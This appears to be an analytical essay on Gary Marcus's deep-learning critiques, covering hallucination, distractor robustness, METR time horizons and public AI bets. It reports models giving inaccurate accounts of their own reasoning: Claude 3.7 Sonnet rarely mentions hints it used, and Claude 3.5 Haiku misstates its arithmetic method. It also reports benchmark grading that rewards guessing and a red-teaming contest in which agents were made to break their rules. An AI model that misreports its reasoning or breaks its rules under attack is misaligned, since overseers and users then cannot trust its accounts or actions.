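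A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, so hallucination is not inevitable. The second stage of training could teach a model to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues think the way researchers grade models discourages this. Of ten well-known benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a model with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining.

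One proposed way to discourage models from guessing is to state a confidence level t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point and declining earns zero. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 80 percent sure should decline, because its expected score from guessing is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. Artificial Analysis' test deducts only one point, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more likely right than wrong.

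The mathematics covers pretraining, while the part about grading is an argument about incentives, not an experiment. Other causes probably contribute to hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate replies during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, but the proof doesn't limit how rare falsehoods can become on the questions people ask. The paper also cites evidence that larger models contain signals of their own uncertainty that training could use.

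Models' false statements have limited how people can use them much more than they have slowed progress. In Artificial Analysis' test of legal work, for example, a document that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains one material falsehood. A lawyer would probably apply the same rule, and so has to check everything the model writes.

### Irrelevant and reworded text

In Jia and Liang's 2017 experiment, distracting sentences more than halved the average accuracy of question-answering networks. Marcus cites one of their examples, a passage saying that John Elway had won the Super Bowl, American football's championship, at 38. One network correctly identified Elway until the researchers added a made-up sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean and a "Champ Bowl".

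In October 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tried something similar on arithmetic. Their test, GSM-Symbolic, used templates to vary the names and numbers in school word problems from GSM8K. This lowered many models' scores but hardly affected the strongest. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, fell from about 95 to 77 percent on problems of this kind.

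Later reasoning models still show the weakness. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added text to 2,766 problems from eleven existing tests of reasoning, reading, bias and the use of tools. These are the average scores:

| Model | Nothing added | Random documents | Unrelated chat | Misleading text written for the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
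| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 8 billion parameters | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

The averages overstate the damage somewhat because Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which a few very low scores pull down. With an ordinary average, Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss in the last column would be about 29 percent instead of 38. The damage was also very uneven. Gemini's score on competition mathematics fell only from 87.7 to 83.2, while its score on questions that draw on several documents collapsed. A person with no reason to distrust a misleading document might also believe it, so the losses from random documents and unrelated chat are better evidence of a flaw specific to the models.

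Accuracy fell as models wrote longer chains of thought about noisy problems. Systems that could use tools did better than plain models on clean problems but worse on noisy ones. Lee and colleagues partly solved the problem by using reinforcement learning to reward a small model for picking out the useful information. Its average score rose from 35.7 to 55.5 with random documents and from 24.6 to 33.4 with misleading text.

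Two studies found that irrelevant details make models less accurate on school math problems in Bengali. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each lost about 20 percent of their accuracy when problems contained two such details. In *DAGGER* (2026), reasoning models lost less accuracy than ordinary ones, but they still lost 14 to 20 points and wrote about five times as many tokens. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so it is uncertain how much the newest ones lose.

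Models' difficulty ignoring irrelevant material matters most for agents, which have to read web pages, emails and old conversations full of it. This limits how much of that work people can hand over. It has not visibly slowed progress on benchmarks, but most benchmarks would not reveal it because their problems contain only relevant information.

### Deliberately misleading inputs

Marcus wrote in 2018 that four years of research had produced no robust defence against inputs designed to fool a network. Image classifiers still lack one. By 2024 the best-defended network reported for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, correctly classified about 74 percent of photographs that researchers had altered to mislead it, whereas people would get about 90 percent right.

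In 2025 the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute ran a public contest to make 22 models, working as agents, break their rules. About 3 percent of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded. If each attempt independently had a 3 percent chance, at least one of 100 would succeed about 95 percent of the time, and most of the agents did break a rule within 10 to 100 attempts.

This limitation mainly affects deployment. A company can accept a 3 percent risk when a chatbot might write something rude, but not when an agent controls a bank account and an attacker can keep trying.

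### Text heard and text read

The organizers of BabyLM, a yearly contest to train language models on very little text, estimate that a child encounters no more than about 100 million words before the teenage years. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so Qwen3 was trained on more than 200,000 times as much text. LeCun objects that this comparison leaves out sight, and that a four-year-old has seen more data than a language model is trained on. He may be right, though blind children also learn to talk without trillions of words.

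Deep learning's heavy need for data is partly avoidable. On tests that were mostly about grammar, the best entries in the first BabyLM contest, trained on 100 million words or fewer, beat some models trained on trillions. Knowledge of the world takes more text, because a model can't learn facts its training text never mentions.

The need for so much data has not slowed language models so far, because enough text was available, but it could soon. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of that. Developers are turning to model-written text and to reinforcement learning, which depends more on problems with checkable answers than on new text.

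A related weakness is that models stop learning when training ends. In 2018, Marcus cited the example of Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu outbreaks from people's searches. It did well at first, then completely missed the 2013 peak because it had not adapted to changes in the world. A language model's parameters are likewise fixed once developers release it. If a user corrects a mistake today, the model will repeat it tomorrow unless the software around it saves the correction and adds it to the next prompt.

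Training a released model further can make it worse. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model, on examples meant to teach it to ignore distractions. Its average score on problems with random documents fell from 35.7 to 21.2, and its score on one test that requires combining facts from several passages fell from 60.4 to 28.7. They attribute such losses to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the network had learned.

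Notes and saved histories partly make up for models' lack of lasting learning, as GPT-6 Astra's much higher ARC-AGI-3 score with its history intact suggests. But an assistant that has to reread its notes every day is a poor substitute for a colleague who has learned the job. This limits how models can be used, though developers have kept up overall progress by training a new model every few months.

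### What researchers can see inside

Marcus thought that networks' opacity was a liability in medicine and finance, though he wrote that how much it mattered in the long run "remains unclear". Researchers can now follow some of what happens inside a large model. In a study published in March 2025, Anthropic asked its Claude 3.5 Haiku model to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found internal activity that represented Texas, followed by activity that led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas activity with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model took two steps and had not just memorized the answer.

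The method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts tested. Analysing even a prompt of a few dozen words took someone several hours, so nobody could check a long document this way.

Asking a model how it reached an answer is easier than tracing its computation, but less reliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and working out its last digit separately. When Anthropic researchers asked how it had done this, it said it had carried the one. In another Anthropic test in 2025, researchers put hints to the answers in the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time.

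It is unknown whether models are becoming easier or harder to understand. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, found that there is no standardized data for tracking explainability over time.

Opacity has done little to slow progress, because developers can improve a model by measuring its answers without knowing how it produces them. But it makes failures harder to fix. An engineer who finds a bug in an ordinary program can change the faulty line, while a developer who finds unwanted behavior in a model has to retrain it and test whether the behavior is gone.

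### Half the time, or four times in five

All these weaknesses affect how often a model finishes a job correctly. Marcus wrote in Nautilus that deep learning is at its best where people need only "rough-ready results". He gave the example of radiology, noting that AI had not replaced a single radiologist six years after Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training them.

The best measure of reliability comes from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems and publishes their time horizons. Besides the length of task that a model completes half the time, its data give the length that a model completes 80 percent of the time, which is always much shorter. The figures for the three newest models here come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes them from METR's data:

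| Model | Released | Completes half the time | Completes four times in five | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes | 37 seconds | About 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |

The gap has not closed in three years. But the tasks that a model can complete 80 percent of the time became more than a hundred times longer, so unreliability did not hold back progress on this measure. Progress even sped up, at least on the revised figures in METR (2026), which put the doubling time of the 50 percent horizon since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 days on METR's earlier set of tasks.

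METR's fitted curve also suggests how far models are from the reliability that a bank or a hospital would want. On this curve, the odds of success fall by the same factor every time the task doubles in length, and for Claude Opus 4.6 that factor is about 1.5. The curve puts its success rate at 50 percent for 12-hour tasks, 60 percent for six-hour tasks, 80 percent for 70-minute tasks and 90 percent for tasks of about 18 minutes. Extending the curve to 99 percent gives tasks of only about 19 seconds.

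That last figure is very rough. Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 61 hours, and a curve fitted to long tasks is a poor guide to very short ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, October 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. Two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, so raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

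Models still seem to handle much shorter tasks in real work than in tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared METR's results with data that Google and OpenAI had published on their own researchers' use of AI. On METR's measure, Claude Mythos Preview completed tasks of about four hours 80 percent of the time. Models at Google and OpenAI reached the same success rate only on tasks of about nine and 16 minutes, respectively. The measurements are not strictly comparable, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert might need only a tenth of the time. Naam also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Even so, the gap is too large for these adjustments to explain easily. Naam also found that the length of real-world tasks OpenAI's models could handle grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts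 based on METR's trend implied.

Other evidence from inside a company suggests the opposite. On 5 November 2026 METR reported on an 11-week investigation of Anthropic. It found that scores on a broad index of capabilities had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. An unreliable assistant can evidently still speed up research when skilled people check its work.

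The weakness could slow progress on work that nobody can check quickly, such as choosing a promising line of research. On 20 November METR published a wider set of tests, with a title describing AI capabilities that "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks call for judgment. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also had to design new tests of AI, which METR's researchers rated, finding none useful.

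## Bets, named tests and surveys

Marcus gave none of his ten concerns a deadline or a pass mark, so judging them is partly subjective. He and other skeptics sometimes described specific tasks that a machine would have to perform, and a few bet money that it would fail.

### The four challenges of 2018

Marcus's 2018 paper proposed four challenges that he thought could not be met by training on large sets of labelled examples. He did not set a date or name a judge for any of them.

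An AI program soon met Marcus's science challenge. He wanted a system that could answer questions needing more than a web search, and he pointed to an Allen Institute for AI contest on eighth-grade science exam questions, whose winner had answered about 59 percent correctly. In September 2019 the institute's own program, Aristo, got more than 90 percent on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams from New York's eighth-grade science exam. Language models such as BERT accounted for much of the improvement.

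The games challenge required transfer, meaning that learning one shooting game would make a system better at another that looked entirely different. In March 2024, DeepMind reported on SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions in commercial 3D games. When the researchers left one game out of its training, SIMA did nearly as well in that game, on average, as an agent trained only on that game. This is close to what Marcus asked for, although each task took only about ten seconds. He also wanted the knowledge to accumulate, which is still hard for models that stop learning after release.

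The comprehension challenge requires a system to answer open-ended questions about any video, text or podcast, such as what will happen if the villain succeeds. Models now do this routinely, but nobody has tested them against Marcus's standard. *One Thousand and One Pairs*, a 2024 study, ran a fairly similar test on recent novels. Readers wrote pairs of statements about each book, one true and one false, and GPT-4o labelled both correctly in 55.8 percent of pairs, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The study predates models that write long reasoning, so its result is a poor guide to what models can do now.

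No robot has met the fourth challenge, which is to build anything from tents to IKEA shelves by following the instructions. Three months after the paper appeared, researchers in Singapore used two robot arms to assemble the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes, but people had worked out the sequence of steps.

### Seven predictions about GPT-4

On Christmas Day 2022, three months before GPT-4 came out, Marcus published seven "dark predictions" about it in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*. He expected the model to:

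1. make stupid errors that were hard to foresee
2. reason unreliably, especially in long and complex scenarios
3. state falsehoods fluently and often
4. produce output too unpredictable to connect to other programs
5. fall short of general intelligence, for example by being unable to drive a car
6. fail to follow human values reliably

The seventh was that scaling would help only up to a point and that within a decade the field would turn to combining language models with other techniques.

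The first three predictions were right, as were the fifth and the sixth, since users soon found ways around GPT-4's safeguards. The fourth was the weakest, because in June 2023 OpenAI gave developers a way to have GPT-4 call functions in their own programs. Many built products on it, though the connection was not perfectly reliable.

Marcus (2025) judged that the predictions had "largely held true" for every model released in 2024, with the seventh prediction still pending. He later reposted the essay with "GPT-5" in place of "GPT-4", adding that he had been "right on the money" the first time. His assessment is fair, but few people expected GPT-4 to be free of errors and falsehoods, so being right about its flaws is little evidence of whether progress was slowing. Marcus also guaranteed in the same essay that "minds will be blown".

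His forecasts for 2024 came closer to predicting a stall, because one was that the year would bring no massive advance. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he gave himself nearly full marks, with "a possible asterisk" for OpenAI's o3, which the company had announced in December but not yet released. The asterisk matters a good deal, since o3 did much better than GPT-4o on Chollet's original puzzles.

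### Six bets

A bet forces both sides to agree on what would count as being wrong. These are the main ones, with their position in late November 2026:

| Skeptical side | Other side | What the skeptic bet on | Deadline | Who decides | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, AI researchers | People expecting human-level AI soon | At most one of a list of milestones reached | 1 January 2026 | Published results | Both conceded in 2023 |
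| Gary Marcus | Elon Musk | AI fails at least three of five tasks | 2029 | Nobody chosen | Musk did not accept |
| Vitor, a blog reader | Scott Alexander | Image generators still muddle detailed scenes | June 2025 | Gwern Branwen, a writer | Alexander won |
| Bryan Caplan, an economist | Matthew Barnett | No AI gets an A on five of six of his exams | January 2029 | Caplan, who marks the exams | GPT-4 earned an A in 2023 |
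| Gary Marcus | Miles Brundage | AI fails at least three of ten tasks | End of 2027 | A panel both men accept | Open |
| Remmelt, a forum writer | Marcus Abramovitch | AI companies' revenue collapses | End of 2026 | Company revenue figures | Abramovitch has asked for payment |

In 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu offered an even-odds bet on longer AI timelines. The milestones they listed included a score above 80 percent on every subject in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and a training run on computers that would cost $1 billion to rent. Barnett gave up on the bet in March 2023, just after GPT-4's release, and Besiroglu did so that December. In February 2025, traders on the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put their chance of being right at 8 percent.

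Barnett had by then bet against Caplan, who had a long record of winning public wagers. In January 2023 Caplan had given ChatGPT one of his economics exams and graded it a D. Two months later GPT-4 got an A on the same exam. Some readers suspected that the answers were in its training data, so Caplan tried a newer exam, and GPT-4 got another A. Barnett needs five A's to win, but these results leave little doubt that he will.

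### Ravens, keys and lipstick

Alexander's bet tested compositional generalization in image generation. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released in 2022, could draw every object in a description but often attached details to the wrong one. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defended his prediction that updates would soon fix such flaws, as they had fixed many of the GPT errors Marcus had listed. Marcus replied that correct answers had become more likely but the underlying problem remained.

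Vitor accepted a $100 bet with Alexander on how an image generator would handle five prompts. One asked for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Another asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. The generator would have ten tries at each prompt, and Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one try was right in every detail.

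In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had already won the bet, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen would not draw people, so he used robots instead, and many readers thought the pictures still got details wrong. The data-labelling company Surge AI had its own raters judge the pictures, and they agreed with the readers. Alexander withdrew the claim and waited. Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus*, an index of Alexander's blog, lists his later post as "Now I Really Won That AI Bet". He used GPT-4o for that attempt, and Branwen agreed that he had won.

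The early claim was mistaken about the images, but Alexander was right about the direction of progress and had allowed enough time. The terms were generous, though, because a generator could win even if it got nine pictures in ten wrong. The result therefore shows that networks can combine familiar parts in new ways, but it doesn't show that they do so reliably. The prompts had also been public for three years.

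### The offers to Musk

In May 2022 Musk tweeted that he expected artificial general intelligence by 2029. Marcus answered with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offering to bet $100,000 that AI in 2029 would not manage three of five tasks he had drawn up with Ernest Davis. Two years later Marcus added that a single system had to do all three. The writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other backers raised the pool to $500,000, according to *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). The futurist Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on the Long Now Foundation's website, but Musk did not reply.

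| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a film and explain the characters' conflicts and motives | Probably close, but without a formal test |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably close, but without a formal test |
| Work as a competent cook in any kitchen | Not met |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Length met, reliability not |
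| Turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check | Close for textbook mathematics, unproven for the rest |

The evidence for the last two is from early 2026. Anthropic reported that a team of its Claude models had written a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, in about 100,000 lines. The compiler could build the Linux operating system but had known faults, and the models could check their work against existing test suites. In mathematics, Josef Urban's *130k Lines of Formal Topology* described using language models to translate much of a standard textbook into machine-checkable form. Most of the work took two weeks and a subscription costing about $100. Research papers are harder to translate because they rely on results that nobody has yet formalized.

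Marcus has therefore not lost, but he could well lose even if no robot ever cooks a meal. In January 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave AI a 96 percent chance of achieving more than two of the tasks before 2030, in response to the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

Marcus took a safer position in 2024, after Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. Marcus's open letter *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* challenged that date, which passed without such a system.

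### Why Brundage needs a masterpiece

The bet between Marcus and Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, has the most careful terms of the six. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* drops physical tasks such as cooking and lets the judges consult anyone they like. The bet is about whether AI could do each task with roughly $1 million of compute and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. The terms also replace "arbitrary" proofs with 20 papers that rely only on mathematics already in formal libraries, a change made after the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the original wording.

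If AI can do eight of the ten tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage needs about a 91 percent chance of winning (20,000 / 22,000) to break even at those stakes. The Metaculus forecasters gave him a 17 percent chance.

Seven of the ten tasks in Marcus's bet with Brundage are ones like following a film, learning a new video game within hours, or writing a legal brief without invented cases. The other three are a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay and a Nobel-caliber discovery, each with little or no human help. Even if AI manages the first seven, Brundage still needs one of those three to win. In January 2025 Marcus predicted with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of the ten that year.

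If Marcus wins, it will show that AI fell short of a very high standard in 2027, but not that progress stalled. A system could go from completing two tasks to completing seven, and Brundage would still lose the bet.

### A crash measured in revenue

In May 2025, Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, agreed on stakes of $5,000 against $25,000, which implies a one-in-six chance of a crash. They defined a crash as at least two of three events:

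- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for either year is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter before the deadline.

By early 2026, commenters on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* were pointing out that Anthropic's annualized revenue had already reached $14 billion, and Abramovitch asked to be paid.

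Then, in about six weeks ending in late November 2026, the seven biggest American technology companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Nvidia's shares dropped about 46 percent in seven weeks, as the Israeli newspaper Globes reported in *החששות מבועה וההשוואה ל-2008*. Remmelt might well have won a bet on share prices. But the money going into AI has not fallen so far. Globes also reported that Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, and that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $202 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Those four companies spent $26 billion more than their operations brought in, so investors have a reason to worry.

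### Scoring 2,218 claims

Marcus has long warned of such a bubble, and on 5 November he wrote that it "may finally have popped" (Marcus (2026), in *Marcus on AI*). That spring, Dave Goldblatt had tried to score all such claims in Marcus's newsletter. For *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, Goldblatt extracted 2,218 claims from 474 posts published since May 2022 and had Claude and ChatGPT score them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026.

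Marcus did best on specific technical faults. Claude marked 57 percent of 120 claims about hallucination as supported. It marked 41 percent of 63 claims about a bubble as contradicted. Goldblatt wrote that the evidence most strongly contradicted the claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, and that Marcus had made more of them as the contradictions accumulated.

The method is too weak to support precise percentages. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, Goldblatt conceded that language models were scoring claims about language models, and that Claude's verdicts were stored without reasons or sources. No person had checked them. ChatGPT's scores were based on AI companies' own documents, which are unlikely to confirm harsh criticism of those companies.

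Counting claims also gives trivial remarks the same weight as central ones. One claim rated as supported is that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. The dataset starts too late to include Marcus's 2018 paper or the Nautilus article, and its verdicts on the bubble claims were made before share prices fell in November. It is a useful index to Marcus's writing, but not a good measure of how often he was right.

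### What researchers thought in 2022

Bets record the views of people confident enough to make them. Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed a wider group in May and June 2022 for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of AI that deals with human language. The 480 respondents gave their own views and guessed what share of their colleagues would agree.

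Survey respondents were asked whether existing methods, scaled up with the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17 percent agreed, though respondents had guessed that 47 percent would. About half thought that linguistic structure or built-in expert knowledge would be necessary, which was also more than respondents had guessed. Most respondents shared Marcus's doubt that scale was enough, though many seem not to have known how common that doubt was, and Marcus often wrote as if the field were convinced otherwise.

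The statement was extreme, so respondents could reject it without expecting a stall. A separate question described an "NLP winter" in which funding and jobs would fall by at least half from their peak. Thirty percent of respondents expected one within ten years and 62 percent within thirty. The ten-year forecast runs until 2032, and spending has risen sharply since the survey.

Many AI researchers still doubted after ChatGPT's release that scaling would lead to general intelligence. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. But researchers had also come to expect powerful AI sooner. Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023 when machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply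 than people, and the combined forecast moved from 2060 to 2047.

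## Slower progress or a final limit: what the claims committed their authors to

Some researchers doubt that scaling will lead to general intelligence, yet expect general intelligence sooner than they used to. These views are consistent, because how quickly a method improves does not determine whether it will stop short of a given level. Skeptics and their critics often confused the speed of progress with its limit, which helps explain how both sides could claim that GPT-4 showed they had been right.

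### Two curves

Let m(t) be the best result at time t on some measure, such as a test score, and let its slope be the amount it rises per year.

- Rate claim: after some date T, the slope of m(t) is lower than it was before.
- Ceiling claim: m(t) stays below some level L at every time t.

To test a claim that progress will slow, people need to know the measure and the date. To test a claim that progress will reach a final limit, they need to know the measure, the level, and the method that will supposedly never reach that level.

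Suppose a system can do tasks that take a person one minute, and that this length doubles every year. Suppose a rival method starts at the same point but can never get past 1,000 minutes. A standard formula for growth with such a limit is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^−t), where t is the number of years.

| Year | No ceiling (minutes) | Ceiling of 1,000 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
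| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years both methods have improved about thirtyfold and differ by only 3 percent. No measurement of AI is that precise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, ranged from 5 to 61 hours. The method with a ceiling makes its biggest yearly gain, about 167 minutes, as it reaches half its limit. Fast progress therefore can't refute the claim that a method has a ceiling, and such a claim is no reason to expect a slowdown soon.

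The phrase "diminishing returns" describes progress relative to what developers put in, while a claim about the rate of progress describes it relative to time. Suppose a score rises by 10 points each time compute grows tenfold. Each point then takes about 26 percent more compute than the one before, so returns diminish from the start. But if developers quadruple their compute every year, the score still rises by a steady 6 points a year, and it slows only if compute growth slows.

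### What four of the texts say

Marcus began his 2018 paper with a section headed "Is deep learning approaching a wall?" and answered that it "may well be". The answer appears below Chollet's remark about diminishing returns, so it looks like a forecast of a slowdown. Nine of the paper's ten concerns have "thus far" in their headings and describe what networks couldn't do at the time, so they don't commit him to any claim about the future. The exception is the eighth, about deep learning's reliance on a stable world, which he derived from the logic of the method.

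Marcus mainly concluded that deep learning had a ceiling. He argued that networks had no general way to go beyond their training space, so the field would have to look for other kinds of solutions to reach general intelligence. The ceiling was practical rather than absolute, since he allowed that with infinite data and infinite computing power "there might be little need for any other technique". He also expected progress below the ceiling. He judged many of the concerns in his pessimistic 2012 article for The New Yorker still valid, "despite major advances" in speech recognition, translation and board games. His biggest fear was that the field would get stuck exploring one accessible kind of model, which is a worry about direction more than speed.

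Marcus wrote only that deep learning might be approaching a wall. Within days, Synced attributed a stronger claim to him when it asked, in *Gary Marcus Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), whether deep learning was "hitting a wall as argued in Marcus' paper".

Piekniewski predicted a slowdown, mostly in interest and money. He was "pretty positive" that a winter was coming, "perhaps sooner rather than later". But he also compared predicting a winter to predicting a stock market crash, which is almost certain to happen at some point but impossible to time, and a forecast like that can't be proved wrong. His technical argument was that extra compute brought little improvement in 2018, and he didn't say that this would always be true. He came closest to claiming a final limit when he discussed self-driving, where the text in VentureBeat says that "a different paradigm is needed".

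The conclusion of "The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" (Thompson et al., 2020) supports both readings. It says that the limits "will soon be constraining for a range of applications", which is a claim about slower progress with a vague date. It also says that deep learning's need for compute limits how far it can improve "in its current form", which is a claim about a ceiling. The paper is the only one of the four to put numbers on its ceilings, such as 5 percent error on ImageNet. These ceilings depend on the cost of computing, so a cheaper method would raise them, and the paper calls for "fundamental rearchitecting" to achieve this.

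"Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Marcus's 2022 essay in Nautilus, makes the boldest claim about slowing progress, and its title is in the present tense. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits", and "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He compared the scaling laws to Moore's law, the trend in chip production that held for decades and then arguably slowed. Words such as "may" and "perhaps" soften the claim, but "already" is closer to a date than anything else in these texts. He was just as plain about a final limit, writing that deep learning would turn out to be "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI requires.

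| Text | What it claims about pace | What it claims about a limit | Date or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2018 | Deep learning may be approaching a wall | General intelligence needs other methods too | No date; data are finite |
| Piekniewski, 2018 | A winter is coming | Self-driving needs a different paradigm | No date |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2020 | Costs will soon hold progress back | Named benchmark scores are out of reach | Only if current trends continue |
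| Marcus, 2022 | Scaling may be reaching its limits | Deep learning alone won't give trustworthy AI | "Already" |

Browning and LeCun claimed only a final limit when they wrote "never" about systems trained on language alone. Pesenti expected growth in compute to slow but still saw fast progress in the field, so he made a claim about how fast spending would grow and did not claim a final limit.

### What Marcus said he had meant

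Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Yann LeCun all mocked the 2022 title. Marcus replied on 9 April, a month after publication, in a tweet preserved on Scene Wiki: "this is what the article was actually about: compositionality." He acknowledged progress in other directions but wrote that there would be no general intelligence without compositionality.

Marcus has since described the essay's subject in several ways. In November 2023, he listed six claims in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, including that hallucinations were not going away and that large language models would not lead to general intelligence. He later told Hoffmann that the essay was "about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI". Marcus (2026) complained that many people misremember the essay, which he said was about neither revenue nor "AI's potential upper limits". By this account, he had argued only that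 scaling up pure language models would not be enough and that AI would also need symbolic tools.

Marcus has also redefined the wall. In *Happy Groundhog Day, The AI Edition*, he wrote that repeatedly failing at the same thing counts as hitting a wall "even if you succeed on other dimensions". By this definition, GPT-4 could be both "amazing" and "a failure", as he called it in Communications of the ACM, because it had not solved the problems of truthfulness and reliability that the essay raised. The definition is coherent, but few people who heard that a field was hitting a wall would guess that the claim allowed for amazing progress.

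Critics saw a retreat to a milder claim. A reader of Marcus's newsletter argued in November 2023 that deep learning had not hit a wall in 2022, because GPT-4 had been a significant advance. The reader thought the milder claim, that deep learning might be approaching a wall, was easier to defend but weak, because it didn't specify how far away the wall was. Someone who appears to be Marcus replied that the reader should go back to the original essay, because none of the problems it raised had a robust solution.

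The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made a broader charge in his newsletter, *The Intrinsic Perspective*. His essay *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs* compared critics, including Marcus, to people who rebuild their sandcastle further up the beach whenever the tide takes it. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a LessWrong post from February 2025, traces the pattern through three rounds. After GPT-3 solved most of the problems that Marcus had collected from GPT-2, he listed 15 that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 solved most of those. He then published mistakes by the free version of ChatGPT, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 made none of the mistakes that the poster rechecked.

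A defender can answer that Marcus never claimed those particular questions were unanswerable. Each list was a sample from the same kinds of problem, and if every new model still fails on fresh samples, his claim about those kinds of problem still holds. Marcus insists that his goalposts "haven't shifted", since he still wants AI that knows what it is talking about. This defence is partly fair, but his claim gave no reason to expect that failures would become harder to find, and they have.

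The essay's text partly supports each side. In Marcus's favour, most of it argues for hybrids and against relying on deep learning alone, and he said that compositionality was the point almost a year before GPT-4 came out, so he can't have made up the ceiling reading to explain GPT-4 away. But compositionality is a small part of the essay, which mentions the relationship between parts and wholes mainly in its list of reasons to prefer hybrids. The essay also supports its passage about scaling limits with DeepMind's finding that larger models were gaining little on some measures, which is evidence about pace.

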